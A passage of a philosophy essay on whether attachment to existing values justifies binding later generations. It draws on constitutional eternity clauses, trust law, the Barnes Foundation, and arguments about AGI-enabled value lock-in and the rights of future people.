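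A better answer is that such a large gain is mainly a reason to create the artificial beings, and we could do that without ending humanity. Suppose people keep a hundredth of the resources, the artificial beings get the rest, and the value of each future shrinks in proportion to its share. The artificial future is then worth 990 and the human one 1. The total is 991, only 9 less than if we replaced everyone. If humanity's survival adds the extra 15 regardless of humanity's size, the total rises to 1,006, which is better than replacing everyone.

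This answer fails if the extra weight must be proportional to value. A human future worth 1 would then get only 0.15 in extra weight, too little to offset a loss of 9. Cohen's idea of cherishing seems to fit the first version better, because a smaller humanity would still be the same humanity, just as All Souls would still be All Souls with half as many fellows. But the first version also has an awkward consequence, since it would give a single village as much extra weight as eight billion people.

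The compromise would also have to last. Unless we could fix our successors' values in advance, the people living on their hundredth of the earth would depend on much more powerful neighbours to keep respecting an agreement their ancestors had made.

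## How have generations tried to bind later ones, and how well did it work?

An agreement to leave people a hundredth of the earth would last only as long as later generations chose to honour it. Lawyers and legislators have worked on smaller versions of this problem for centuries. They can declare part of a constitution unamendable, enforce permanent conditions on a gift, or forbid owners to demolish a building.

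### Clauses that nobody may amend

The best-known unamendable clause is in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can amend most of it. But Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. If the legislature passed such an amendment, the Federal Constitutional Court could strike it down.

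The drafters had in mind the Enabling Act of 1933, which gave Hitler's dictatorship an appearance of legality. Thomas Dehler, who later became justice minister, wanted to make sure that no revolutionary could claim to have set the constitution aside legally, though he didn't expect a clause to stop another dictator. Under Article 146, however, the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

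At the end of 2015, about four in five national constitutions had at least one clause that made some amendments unusually hard or impossible. Outright bans are less common. In Europe and post-socialist Central Asia, 19 of 57 constitutions had a general ban on amending some part. The oldest ban still in force, from 1814, protects the "spirit" of Norway's constitution.

Constitutional clauses that forbid certain amendments have sometimes been amended or replaced themselves. Portugal's constitution of 1976, written after a revolution, ruled out any amendment that abandoned collective ownership of the main means of production. After the country joined the European Communities in 1986, its politicians found this clause inconvenient and used a simple amendment to make it protect a mixed economy instead. In 1925 Albania banned any return to monarchy. Three years later its president made himself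 king, and his new constitution kept the ban on amendment but used it to protect the monarchy.

Courts sometimes enforce unamendable clauses. Hein, in *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, examined 114 decisions by the highest courts of European countries between 1945 and 2016. In 28 of them, judges struck down an amendment because of such a clause. Hein thinks only about a third of those rulings helped protect essentials such as democracy or human rights, and that most of the rest wrongly restricted self-government. Other scholars might classify the cases differently, and court records can't show how many amendments politicians never proposed because of a clause. But the study suggests that an unamendable clause gives much power to the judges who interpret it, and they may not use that power as the drafters hoped.

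### How long do constitutions last?

An unamendable clause usually disappears with the constitution that contains it, unless the next constitution repeats it. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identified 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789, including interim and reinstated ones. They estimate a mean lifespan of 17 years. Half end by age 18, about 7% last less than two years, and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years, which is also the limit Jefferson proposed.

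Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer. Elkins and colleagues estimate that one with fairly easy amendment rules has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one with fairly strict rules. They argue that a ruler who can't change an inconvenient rule legally is more likely to throw out the whole document. Getúlio Vargas did so in Brazil in 1937, when the constitution would have prevented his re-election. The comparison accounts for coups, wars and economic development, but countries that choose flexible rules may differ in other ways.

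A new constitution also tends to keep much of the old one. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between replacement constitutions and their predecessors, compared with 0.98 between the old and new versions when a country only amended its constitution. So a provision can outlive the constitution meant to protect it if later drafters still want it.

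Newer figures suggest that countries in some regions now replace their constitutions less often. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, calculates that the constitutions in force in Western Europe, the United States and Canada have a mean age of 105 years. The mean would be about 95 without Britain's uncodified constitution, which he dates to 1689. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the mean is 42.

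But a constitution that stays in force may still change a great deal. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* reports that updating the project's database to the end of 2025 added four new constitutions and 74 amendments. Germany has amended the Basic Law around 70 times, according to *Does Germany’s Basic Law need an update?* (2026), but has not changed the core that the eternity clause protects.

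### Gifts with conditions

Private owners can bind later people through a trust, in which trustees hold property and must use it as the owner directed. Since the seventeenth century, English law has limited this power with the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, the rule makes a gift void unless it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the owner made the gift.

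Under the rule against perpetuities, a woman can leave her house to the first of her grandchildren to reach 21. All her children will have been born by the time she dies, so any grandchild who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of a parent's death (the law allows for pregnancy). If she instead left the house to her first great-grandchild to reach 30, the gift would normally fail, because that child's parents might not have been born when she died. The rule lets people leave the ownership of property unsettled for roughly a century after they die. England has relaxed it to allow 125 years for most new trusts, and South Dakota abolished it in 1983.

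Charitable trusts can last forever because they benefit the public. In return, courts can revise a purpose that has become impossible or impractical, under a doctrine called cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible"). Francis Jackson of Boston left money to turn public opinion against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery before his trustees could spend it. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to educating freed people in the South.

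Courts don't usually let trustees depart from a donor's instructions just because the money would do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. Her oil shares rose in value to several hundred million dollars, and the trustee asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 a California judge refused. Someone trying to maximise value would probably have allowed it. The result resembles value conservatism, but the judge was protecting a donor's instructions rather than a valuable thing.

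### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, who made his fortune from an antiseptic, set up a foundation in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia, in 1922. Its collection came to include 181 paintings by Renoir, 69 by Cézanne and 59 by Matisse. Barnes distrusted museums and the art establishment, and wanted working people to learn how to look at pictures. He hung the paintings in groups, alongside door hinges, furniture and African sculpture, to show similarities in shape and colour.

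The Barnes Foundation's governing documents required every picture to stay exactly where it was after Barnes's death. The trustees could not lend or sell any of the collection, or add to it. They had to run the foundation mainly as a school, admit the public only at limited times, and hold no society parties. Barnes also gave Lincoln University, a historically Black institution, the right to nominate four of the five trustees. He died in a car crash in 1951.

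The foundation began to depart from his conditions within a decade. Pennsylvania sued because the public lacked access to the tax-exempt gallery, and in 1961 the foundation began to admit visitors regularly. In the 1990s a court let it send some paintings on a world tour to pay for repairs, despite the ban on lending. The foundation was also running out of money. Barnes had restricted the endowment to cautious investments such as government bonds, which inflation eroded, and the trustees spent heavily on legal disputes, including one with their neighbours.

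In 2002 the trustees asked a court for permission to move the gallery to central Philadelphia and enlarge the board. Three wealthy charities had promised to help raise $150 million if the court agreed. Judge Stanley Ott applied the doctrine of deviation, which lets a court change the terms on which trustees run a charity when unforeseen circumstances threaten its purpose. He had to decide whether moving was the least drastic change that would save the foundation. Opponents suggested selling land and works not on display, but he concluded that this would not raise enough, and he approved the move in December 2004.

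The local county later offered to help finance the gallery in Merion. In 2008 Ott ruled that neither the county nor a group of objectors had legal standing to reopen the case.

The new building opened in 2012. Architects reproduced the old rooms in nearly the same proportions, and curators hung the pictures as Barnes had grouped them. The collection stayed together, the classes continued, and many more people could visit. But the collection lost the building and garden that Barnes had made for it, and Matisse's mural *The Dance* is no longer in the room he painted it for. Lincoln University lost its majority and now nominates five of the fifteen trustees.

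Whether this counts as conserving the Barnes depends on what was valuable. The paintings and nearly all of Barnes's arrangement survived, but outside funders may have turned the foundation into a different institution, as Cohen feared would happen to All Souls. The judge could reply that without the money there might soon have been no foundation to conserve. Barnes's rules about investment and access, which he had meant to protect the gallery, had also helped to make the foundation poor and so contributed to the case for moving the gallery.

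### Listed buildings

Governments can also protect a valuable thing whatever its owner wants. England's national heritage list has about 400,000 entries, including buildings and statues. The owner of a listed building needs special permission to demolish it or make changes that affect its character. Planners weigh the harm against the public benefits, and may approve major harm only in exceptional cases.

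This is probably the closest thing in law to Cohen's bias. The owner of a listed theatre can't normally get permission to replace it just by showing that the new one would be slightly better, but a large enough public benefit may justify the loss. Ministers can also remove a building from the list.

International listing gives weaker protection. In 2004 UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, made the Elbe Valley at Dresden a World Heritage Site. The next year, the city's residents voted for a new road bridge across it. Construction went ahead despite UNESCO's objections, and in 2009 the valley lost its status.

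### Interpreting, amending and ignoring

All these instruments depend on living people to apply them. That gives later generations several ways to escape, even if they respect the law.

Later generations have to interpret the rules they inherit, because the people who wrote them could not foresee every case. The German eternity clause protects human dignity, but its drafters did not list everything that dignity requires. In 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that a person serving a life sentence must have a real chance of regaining freedom. The ruling gave the 1949 wording a more definite meaning without changing it. Ott also relied on interpretation when he decided that Barnes's purpose mattered more than the location.

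People can also amend a rule, as the Portuguese did, or ignore it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except the sun disc, Aten. He declared in his monuments' names that they would last forever. After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and pulled down many of the monuments.

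A binding rule makes little difference to successors who agree with it, and those who hate it can usually find a way round it. It probably matters most to people who mildly disagree with it but don't think changing it is worth the trouble. It is also easier to make people preserve an object than an outlook. A court could make the Barnes trustees hang a Cézanne above a particular chest, but it could not make them share Barnes's distrust of museums.

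### Could advanced AI remove these limits?

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could make much stronger binding possible. They think governments have fallen in the past because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion by people on whom the rulers depended. Their argument that a future institution could avoid these dangers has three main steps:

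1. **It could preserve its values in detail.** We can't ask the authors of the Bible about a dilemma they never imagined. But an institution could store an entire mind, either a digital copy of a human one or an AI that had studied the founders' wishes, and consult it about new cases.
2. **It could carry them out faithfully.** Human officials have aims of their own, but AI systems that shared the institution's goals could do all the necessary work. Other systems could test and supervise them, and reset any that began to drift.
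3. **It could defend itself.** If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and gave it enough strength, it could watch for rivals and stop them. It could keep copies of everything essential in many places, so that no local disaster would destroy it.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or justified.

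The storage part of the argument is strong. Suppose each of three copies of a file has a 1% chance of an error at a given point. If we accept what the majority of copies contain, the chance of a mistake there falls to about 0.03%, or about 0.001% with five copies. This works only if the errors are independent, which is why the copies should be in different places.

Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about the second step. Error correction keeps data from changing by accident, but an AI that acts in the world also has to learn, and what it learns might change its goals. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks this is a serious obstacle. The goals of a brain or an economy emerge from many parts that interact and sometimes compete, so there may be nothing definite to copy and protect. Goals in software are also easier to edit than human ones,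 so they could drift faster.

He adds a problem about self-improvement, quoting the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If each rewrite of a system has an independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one of *n* rewrites does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million risk of going wrong, the chance that at least one of a million rewrites goes wrong is about 63%. A system could avoid this risk by proving in advance that each change is safe, but Tomasik doubts this is practical for systems that learn in complex and obscure ways.

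As a partial answer, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could keep its original minds unchanged, wake fresh copies for important decisions, and compare the judgements of copies given different briefings. This should catch many random errors. However, a mind from the distant past would need to learn a great deal before it could judge a changed world, and whoever briefed it could influence its verdict. Interpretation would still be necessary, though it would be harder to abuse.

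If that were still too risky, the institution could ban dangerous lines of philosophical thought or stop technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think this would make stability on Earth for millions of years quite easy to achieve. But it would work only for people whose values allowed such stagnation, which would exclude anyone who wanted to preserve scholarship or human creativity.

Tomasik allows that goals could eventually become stable. An agent that cares about its goals has a strong reason to protect them, and if a civilisation ever managed to, its goals might stay fixed indefinitely. But he expects values to drift a long way before then, so the ones it finally preserved might be almost completely alien to people alive today.

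## May we, or must we, impose our values on our successors?

Even if people alive today learned how to fix their own values for ever, they would still have to ask whether they may do it. Most ways of handing on values are much milder. Suppose the society that mourns each of its dead for a year learns that its successors will give up the vigil for a slightly better practice. It could respond in several ways, each of which leaves the successors less choice than the one before:

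1. It could record the vigil, with its songs and the reasons for it, for later people to read or ignore.
2. It could set an example by carrying on the vigil where young people can see it.
3. It could teach children to hold vigils and to admire people who grieve.
4. It could entrench the vigil in law, so that later people would need a special majority to drop it.
5. It could fix its successors' values so that they could never revise them, either by altering their minds or by setting up an institution that nobody could resist.

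The order is only rough, because a school that hides every alternative may leave its pupils less choice than a law that two-thirds of a legislature can repeal.

A maximiser can object even to setting an example, if the example delays a change for the better. So it matters whether attachment to present values permits people to do less than the best.

### The case for permission

No generation can avoid shaping the next. Children pick up their parents' language, manners and loyalties before they can question them. Millum points out in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that most of us would criticise parents who didn't try to shape their child's moral character. So it can't be wrong in general to influence what successors value. But that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable, just as the fact that all drivers put other people at some risk doesn't excuse driving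 drunk.

Attachment also gives people agent-relative reasons. A mother may spend her savings on her own son's education even if another child would benefit slightly more, and a mourner may spend her evenings teaching laments even if another kind of song would be slightly better. But these reasons usually apply only to how people use their own time and money. The mother may not alter the other child's exam marks, and the mourner's love of laments doesn't obviously entitle her to decide what strangers will sing in three hundred years.

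A bolder argument is that successors who don't exist yet have no values to override. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes views on which it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but neither good nor bad to create new preferences and satisfy those. On such a view, replacing your present attachments with others would be bad for you, but nobody would lose anything if children grew up loving the vigil and never wanted anything else. According to the essay, it is fairly likely that people will be able to reprogramme artificial minds. The argument would apply most directly to such minds, since whoever builds one may have to give it some initial values.

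This argument would also allow a generation to bring up its children to be content with bare hills and dirty rivers, and then use up the forests itself. Most people would say the children had a claim to something better, even if they never complained.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974) argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* that people who don't exist yet can have such claims. In his view, they have contingent rights, which protect the interests they are sure to have once they come into existence. He compared them to shadowy human figures in the distance, whom we must not bomb even though we can't tell who they are or how many. His examples of these interests were living space, fertile soil and fresh air, which people need whatever they value. They also seem to need the ability to notice and correct mistakes. Anyone who cares about honouring the dead, for example,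 has an interest in finding out whether they are doing it badly.

Successors whose values we had fixed might never miss that ability. But Feinberg also argued that people can be harmed without knowing it. If a libel makes hundreds of strangers in a remote part of the country despise you, it has injured you even if you never hear about it. The comparison is imperfect because you already cared about your reputation, whereas the successors might grow up without caring whether their values were right.

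In any case, successors don't remain without values for long. Generations overlap, and children start to form their own values well before their education ends. Laws take effect later still. Entrenching the vigil makes little difference to people who love it, so it mainly affects those who have already come to value something else, and it overrides those values.

### Keeping a thing and controlling people

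A reason to keep a valuable thing does not justify every means of keeping it. Someone who loves an opera house may give it money and campaign against its closure, but may not force the neighbours to attend. This limit seldom matters for statues, because a town can keep a statue by looking after the bronze. But a practice consists of what people do and feel, so mourners who want their vigil to continue after their deaths must rely on other people to hold it.

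Cohen's principles support this objection. He put justice before conservation, so if successors have a just claim to govern themselves, that claim takes priority over the vigil. The third idea in his account, accepting the given, also counts against designing other people's values. Quigley quotes his remark that an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" is repugnant, and people who engineered their successors' values would take that attitude towards those successors. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* raises a similar worry about building a world to suit our tastes and fears, when the people who must live in it may find meaning in very different things.

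A conservative could reply that there is nothing to accept as given until the successors have formed some values. That is a fair point about particular values. But people already have the capacity to question what their parents taught them, and fixing successors' values would remove that capacity or make it useless.

### A child's right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, Feinberg proposed a limit on what adults may do to people who cannot yet choose for themselves. As Millum explains, he thought children have "rights-in-trust", which resemble an adult's rights to make their own choices, but which other people must save until the child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down a pavement, but anyone who cut off its legs would violate in advance its right to do so. Feinberg called these rights collectively the child's right to an open future.

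Millum distinguishes three readings of this right:

- On the strong reading, adults must keep open as many as possible of the options that the child could one day be entitled to choose.
- On the moderate reading, they must make sure that the child will have a reasonable range of options.
- On the weak reading, they must only protect the child's developing capacity to make choices.

Millum rejects the strong reading with an example. A sect admits only people whom it baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter at home for free. If Graeme refuses, his daughter can never join the sect, but he has hardly violated her rights. Millum finds the moderate reading more plausible, but he points out that Feinberg gave no method for deciding which options belong in the range.

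In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) also finds a gap in Feinberg's reasoning for that right. Feinberg seems to argue that because others may not make an adult's choices for her, they may not make those choices in advance while she is a child. But respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby has not yet made any decision for others to respect. Millum concludes that there is no distinctive right to an open future, since whatever is sound in the idea follows from the child's interests or from other rights.

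Even if the right exists, it leaves parents largely free to pass on their values. Feinberg himself wrote that parents are "permitted and indeed expected" to do so by example and precept, although he thought the state should ideally let a wide and random mix of influences reach every child. Millum points out that adults have no right to stop others from influencing their preferences. A friend who puts you off whisky by explaining the evidence about alcohol and cancer does you no wrong. She would wrong you if she hypnotised you without your consent, but because of her method, not because your preferences changed. Similarly, parents don't violate a child's future rights just by shaping what she wants, though they would wrong her by brainwashing her until she could not think for herself.

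### From children to generations

Parents make decisions for a child because the child can't yet make them, and their authority ends when the child grows up. Paine relied on this limit when he denied that one generation could bind the next. A generation that entrenches a law claims authority over successors who may have been adults for decades. So the comparison with children may justify teaching our successors our values, but not controlling them once they are adults.

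Another difference is that a child of strict parents can still meet neighbours and read books that disagree with them. If a whole generation brings up its children the same way, those children may never meet anyone who disagrees. Uniform teaching is therefore more worrying across a society than within a family. But individual parents don't have to be neutral, so long as parents differ from one another and their children can mix.

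Like Graeme, a generation cannot keep every option open. While the mourners keep up their vigil, they may fail to start another ceremony that would have been old and well loved in three hundred years. The strong reading is therefore as implausible for generations as it is for children.

The weak reading carries over much better. Millum thinks most philosophers accept that children have a claim to develop into people who can make their own decisions, and this claim is no weaker when ten million children have it. The claim is enough to rule out altering successors' minds so that they can't revise their values. If an institution left their minds alone but suppressed every attempt at change, it would be coercing adults, and we can object to that without a theory of childhood.

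### The successors' values will exist too

There is also a symmetry argument against imposing values, which uses the conservative's own principle. It is an inference from what Cohen and Bader wrote about particular valuable things, and neither of them made this argument about value systems.

Suppose the vigil is worth 100, the successors' practice would be worth 105, and an existing practice gets an extra weight of 15. The mourners should keep the vigil, because it counts for 115 against 105. But if the change happens anyway, Bader's point about the reformed All Souls applies. Two centuries later, the successors' practice counts for 120 against 100 for a revived vigil. If our values have a claim to be kept because they exist, the successors' values will have the same claim once they exist.

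This argument rules out some plans. If the mourners set up an institution that would lie dormant for two centuries and then restore the vigil by force, it would destroy an existing practice for the sake of a less valuable one. But the argument does not yet rule out the mourners preventing the change, because the successors' practice would then never exist and so would never have a claim. Whether the mourners have a conservative reason to prevent the change depends on which things the bias covers.

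If the bias covers only what exists now, the successors' practice gets no extra weight until somebody takes it up, so the mourners have a reason to stop it from starting. But this may not last long, because generations overlap. Once a few young people begin to honour the dead in the new way, both practices exist, and the older people have some reason to leave the new one alone.

On Cohen's wider version, which resembles one of O'Brien's formulations, the bias also covers things that will exist whatever we do. If the change is certain to come, both practices get the extra 15, and the bias favours neither. The mourners might still be able to delay the change, so that it comes in 100 years instead of 20. Bader notes that Cohen left cases like this unclear. Cherishing a thing might commit us to putting off its inevitable replacement, or the delay might show too little respect for what is coming.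 If the delay would give the vigil 80 more years and its successor 80 fewer, the two extra weights seem to cancel. Since the successors' practice is better, the mourners then have no reason to delay it.

The result changes if the mourners can prevent the change altogether. Whether the successors' practice ever exists then depends on what the mourners choose, so the wider bias does not cover it, and only the vigil gets the extra weight. This implies that a generation would have to respect its successors' values only if it were too weak to prevent them. It is hard to believe that gaining the power to impose one's values could remove an objection to imposing them.

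The conservative could avoid this result by saying that successors are certain to have some values, even if we can determine which. But then Bader's objection about replacements applies. If all that matters is that some value system will exist, we have no reason to prefer our own.

If attachment to our values permits us to impose them on our successors, it also permitted the gentlemen of 1700 to impose theirs on us, including their approval of duelling. We have many of the values we cherish only because earlier people failed to make theirs permanent. A conservative can answer that being permitted to try doesn't guarantee success, just as two runners may both try to win the same race. This is a good answer, but it supports trying to persuade the next generation, not controlling it, because runners may not trip each other.

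### What attachment permits

The mourners may record the vigil and carry it on, even if they know of something slightly better, because doing so leaves their successors free. They may also teach it as something they love, and explain why, as long as they let the children learn about other ways of honouring the dead and don't make them afraid to doubt. Millum adds that parents may act wrongly by refusing to consider any view but their own, and that racial prejudices learned in early childhood may go on affecting people who have rejected the beliefs behind them. So even teachers who don't brainwash anyone should be careful about what they teach the very young.

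Law is a harder case. The mourners may create a public holiday for vigils or pay for a choir, since later people can end these arrangements by an ordinary vote. Attachment alone doesn't seem to justify making repeal much harder than that. If repeal needs a two-thirds majority, 34% of the successors can keep a law in force that the other 66% reject. Some entrenched laws have a better defence. A ban on slavery protects people from a grave injustice, which would be a reason to entrench it even if nobody felt attached to it.

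Being attached to our values does not permit us to fix those of our successors. Attachment gives the mourners a reason to want the vigil to continue, but justice entitles their successors to think and choose for themselves.

### Who would owe it to whom?

The mourners may have to work to keep the vigil going, even if they aren't allowed to force it on anyone. Cohen's bias towards existing value can require active preservation, and Scheffler remarked in his Oxford lectures that a conservator's job is not simply to do nothing. So if the vigil will die out unless somebody teaches it, the mourners have a reason to teach it.

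But you can have a reason to do something without having a duty to do it. You may have a reason to learn the cello, for example, but you wrong nobody if you don't. To show that the mourners owe it to someone to pass on the vigil, we have to say whom they owe it to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, a central question in this field is whether justice can give living people duties to past people as well as future ones.

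They could hardly owe it to the vigil itself. Feinberg thought some people may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, but not a duty to the building, because it has no wishes or aims and therefore no good of its own. Nebel is more willing to say that things can go well or badly for objects and activities, but it would still be strange to say that people who stop holding vigils have wronged the vigil.

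The dead are better candidates, since a daughter who promised her mother a vigil presumably owes her one. Feinberg held that some of our interests survive us, which is why we honour wills and keep promises to people who have died. But he added that such interests are "not immortal". In 1974 he thought we owed it to the Kennedy brothers not to tell their contemporaries damaging lies about them, but that we could hardly expect the law to protect Julius Caesar from historians. A duty to the dead mourners might therefore fade within a few generations. His examples also concern a person's own body, property and reputation, and it is much less clear that the mourners have a similar stake in what strangers will value in three hundred years.

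The successors will have interests we ought to protect, but they will also have a better practice, so it is hard to see how losing the vigil would wrong them. Feinberg imagined everyone in the world freely agreeing to have no more children. He thought the end of humanity would then be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights. If so, the end of a single practice could also be sad without wronging anyone.

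A people might also owe something to itself. Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, argues that a people, understood as a group that spans generations, has a duty to itself to live sustainably, because its self-determination depends on doing so. The argument avoids a familiar problem about future individuals, since a people can remain the same people whoever its later members are. If we extend Kwan's argument to values, it supports passing on whatever self-government depends on, such as a willingness to settle disputes by discussion. It gives much less support to the vigil, because the successors will also belong to the people and share its right to govern itself.

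### Does the reason outlive the mourners?

On Cohen's account, everyone has a reason to keep the vigil for as long as people hold vigils, so grandchildren who inherit the practice have some reason to continue it even if they find it dull. Neighbouring peoples have a reason too, though perhaps only to help, for example by paying for an archive.

On Scheffler's account, children who never come to value the vigil have no such reason to carry it on. The mourners could therefore have a reason to offer the vigil even if nobody has a matching reason to accept it.

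On Nebel's account, the reason to continue the vigil depends on whether lasting longer would be good for the vigil itself. If the vigil has a good of its own, that good may depend on its purpose, which is to honour the dead. A vigil that still serves this purpose might benefit from continuing, even after the original mourners have died. It is less clear how it would benefit if nobody saw any point in it.

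Quigley thinks the reason to preserve a way of life lasts only as long as the people whom its loss would hurt. It supports letting old people live out their lives among customs they know. He applies this even to arrangements that have become unjust. Suppose people settle in suburbs when there is nothing wrong with that, and it later turns out that justice and the climate require a different kind of housing. Losing their way of life would still harm them. That is a reason to make the change considerately, but not to preserve the suburbs for people who aren't born yet.

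Quigley also considers whether we should be conservative about our own conservatism, since it too may be an existing valuable thing. He thinks that would go too far, and writes that "conservatism should not defend itself". If he is right, the mourners have no special reason to raise successors who are equally attached to inherited things.

Cohen's account therefore implies the strongest demand on successors, but none of the four accounts shows that a reason to keep a practice creates a duty to make other people share it.

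### Keeping our values available

A weaker duty is easier to defend. We might owe it to our successors to leave them able to know what we valued and to adopt it if they want to. The duty would be to them, because anyone can discard something valuable by mistake, and people can't correct that mistake if they don't know what they discarded. This is close to the moderate reading of the right to an open future. The symmetry argument doesn't defeat this duty, because every generation can leave its values available without preventing the next from doing the same.

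The duty would normally require records, and it might sometimes require more. Zwarthoed (2016), in *Should Future Generations be Content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, argues that it would be wrong to leave a world without other living things, even if technology could do everything nature now does for human survival and later people were satisfied with the result. Availability may be part of the reason, since some values stay available only if we keep the things that people value. People who had only films of birds could learn that their ancestors loved birdsong, but they couldn't go out and listen to a living bird.

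Unjust practices are different, because nobody has to keep them available for use. But successors should be able to learn why men fought duels and how slaveholders defended slavery, partly so that they can recognise similar excuses.

No one can keep everything, either. Suppose it takes 20 people to keep a practice alive and each person can manage only one. A town of 8,000 people could then maintain at most 400 practices, and doing so would leave no time to develop new ones. The town would have to choose which to keep, and its choices would influence what its successors value. Millum's complaint about the moderate reading also applies here, because the duty doesn't specify which options matter most. It seems sensible to start with those that would be hardest to recover, so a lament that people know only by ear should come before one that somebody has written down.

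The capacity to grieve is the hardest example. Suppose the successors could have children who would never feel grief and could not pass the capacity on. This would spare the children pain, but none of their descendants could mourn or fully understand a lament. The duty to keep values available counts against having such children, although fulfilling that duty would require some people to bear pain so that others will have a choice. A drug that people could stop taking would avoid most of the conflict, since adults could escape grief without deciding for everyone after them.

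A value conservative will want more than this, because the practice still ends if everyone can hold a vigil but nobody does. Cohen's bias gives a reason to keep at least a few people holding vigils, and the mourners can try to recruit them. But if nobody in a later generation wants to sit up with the dead, the mourners may not force anyone to do it.
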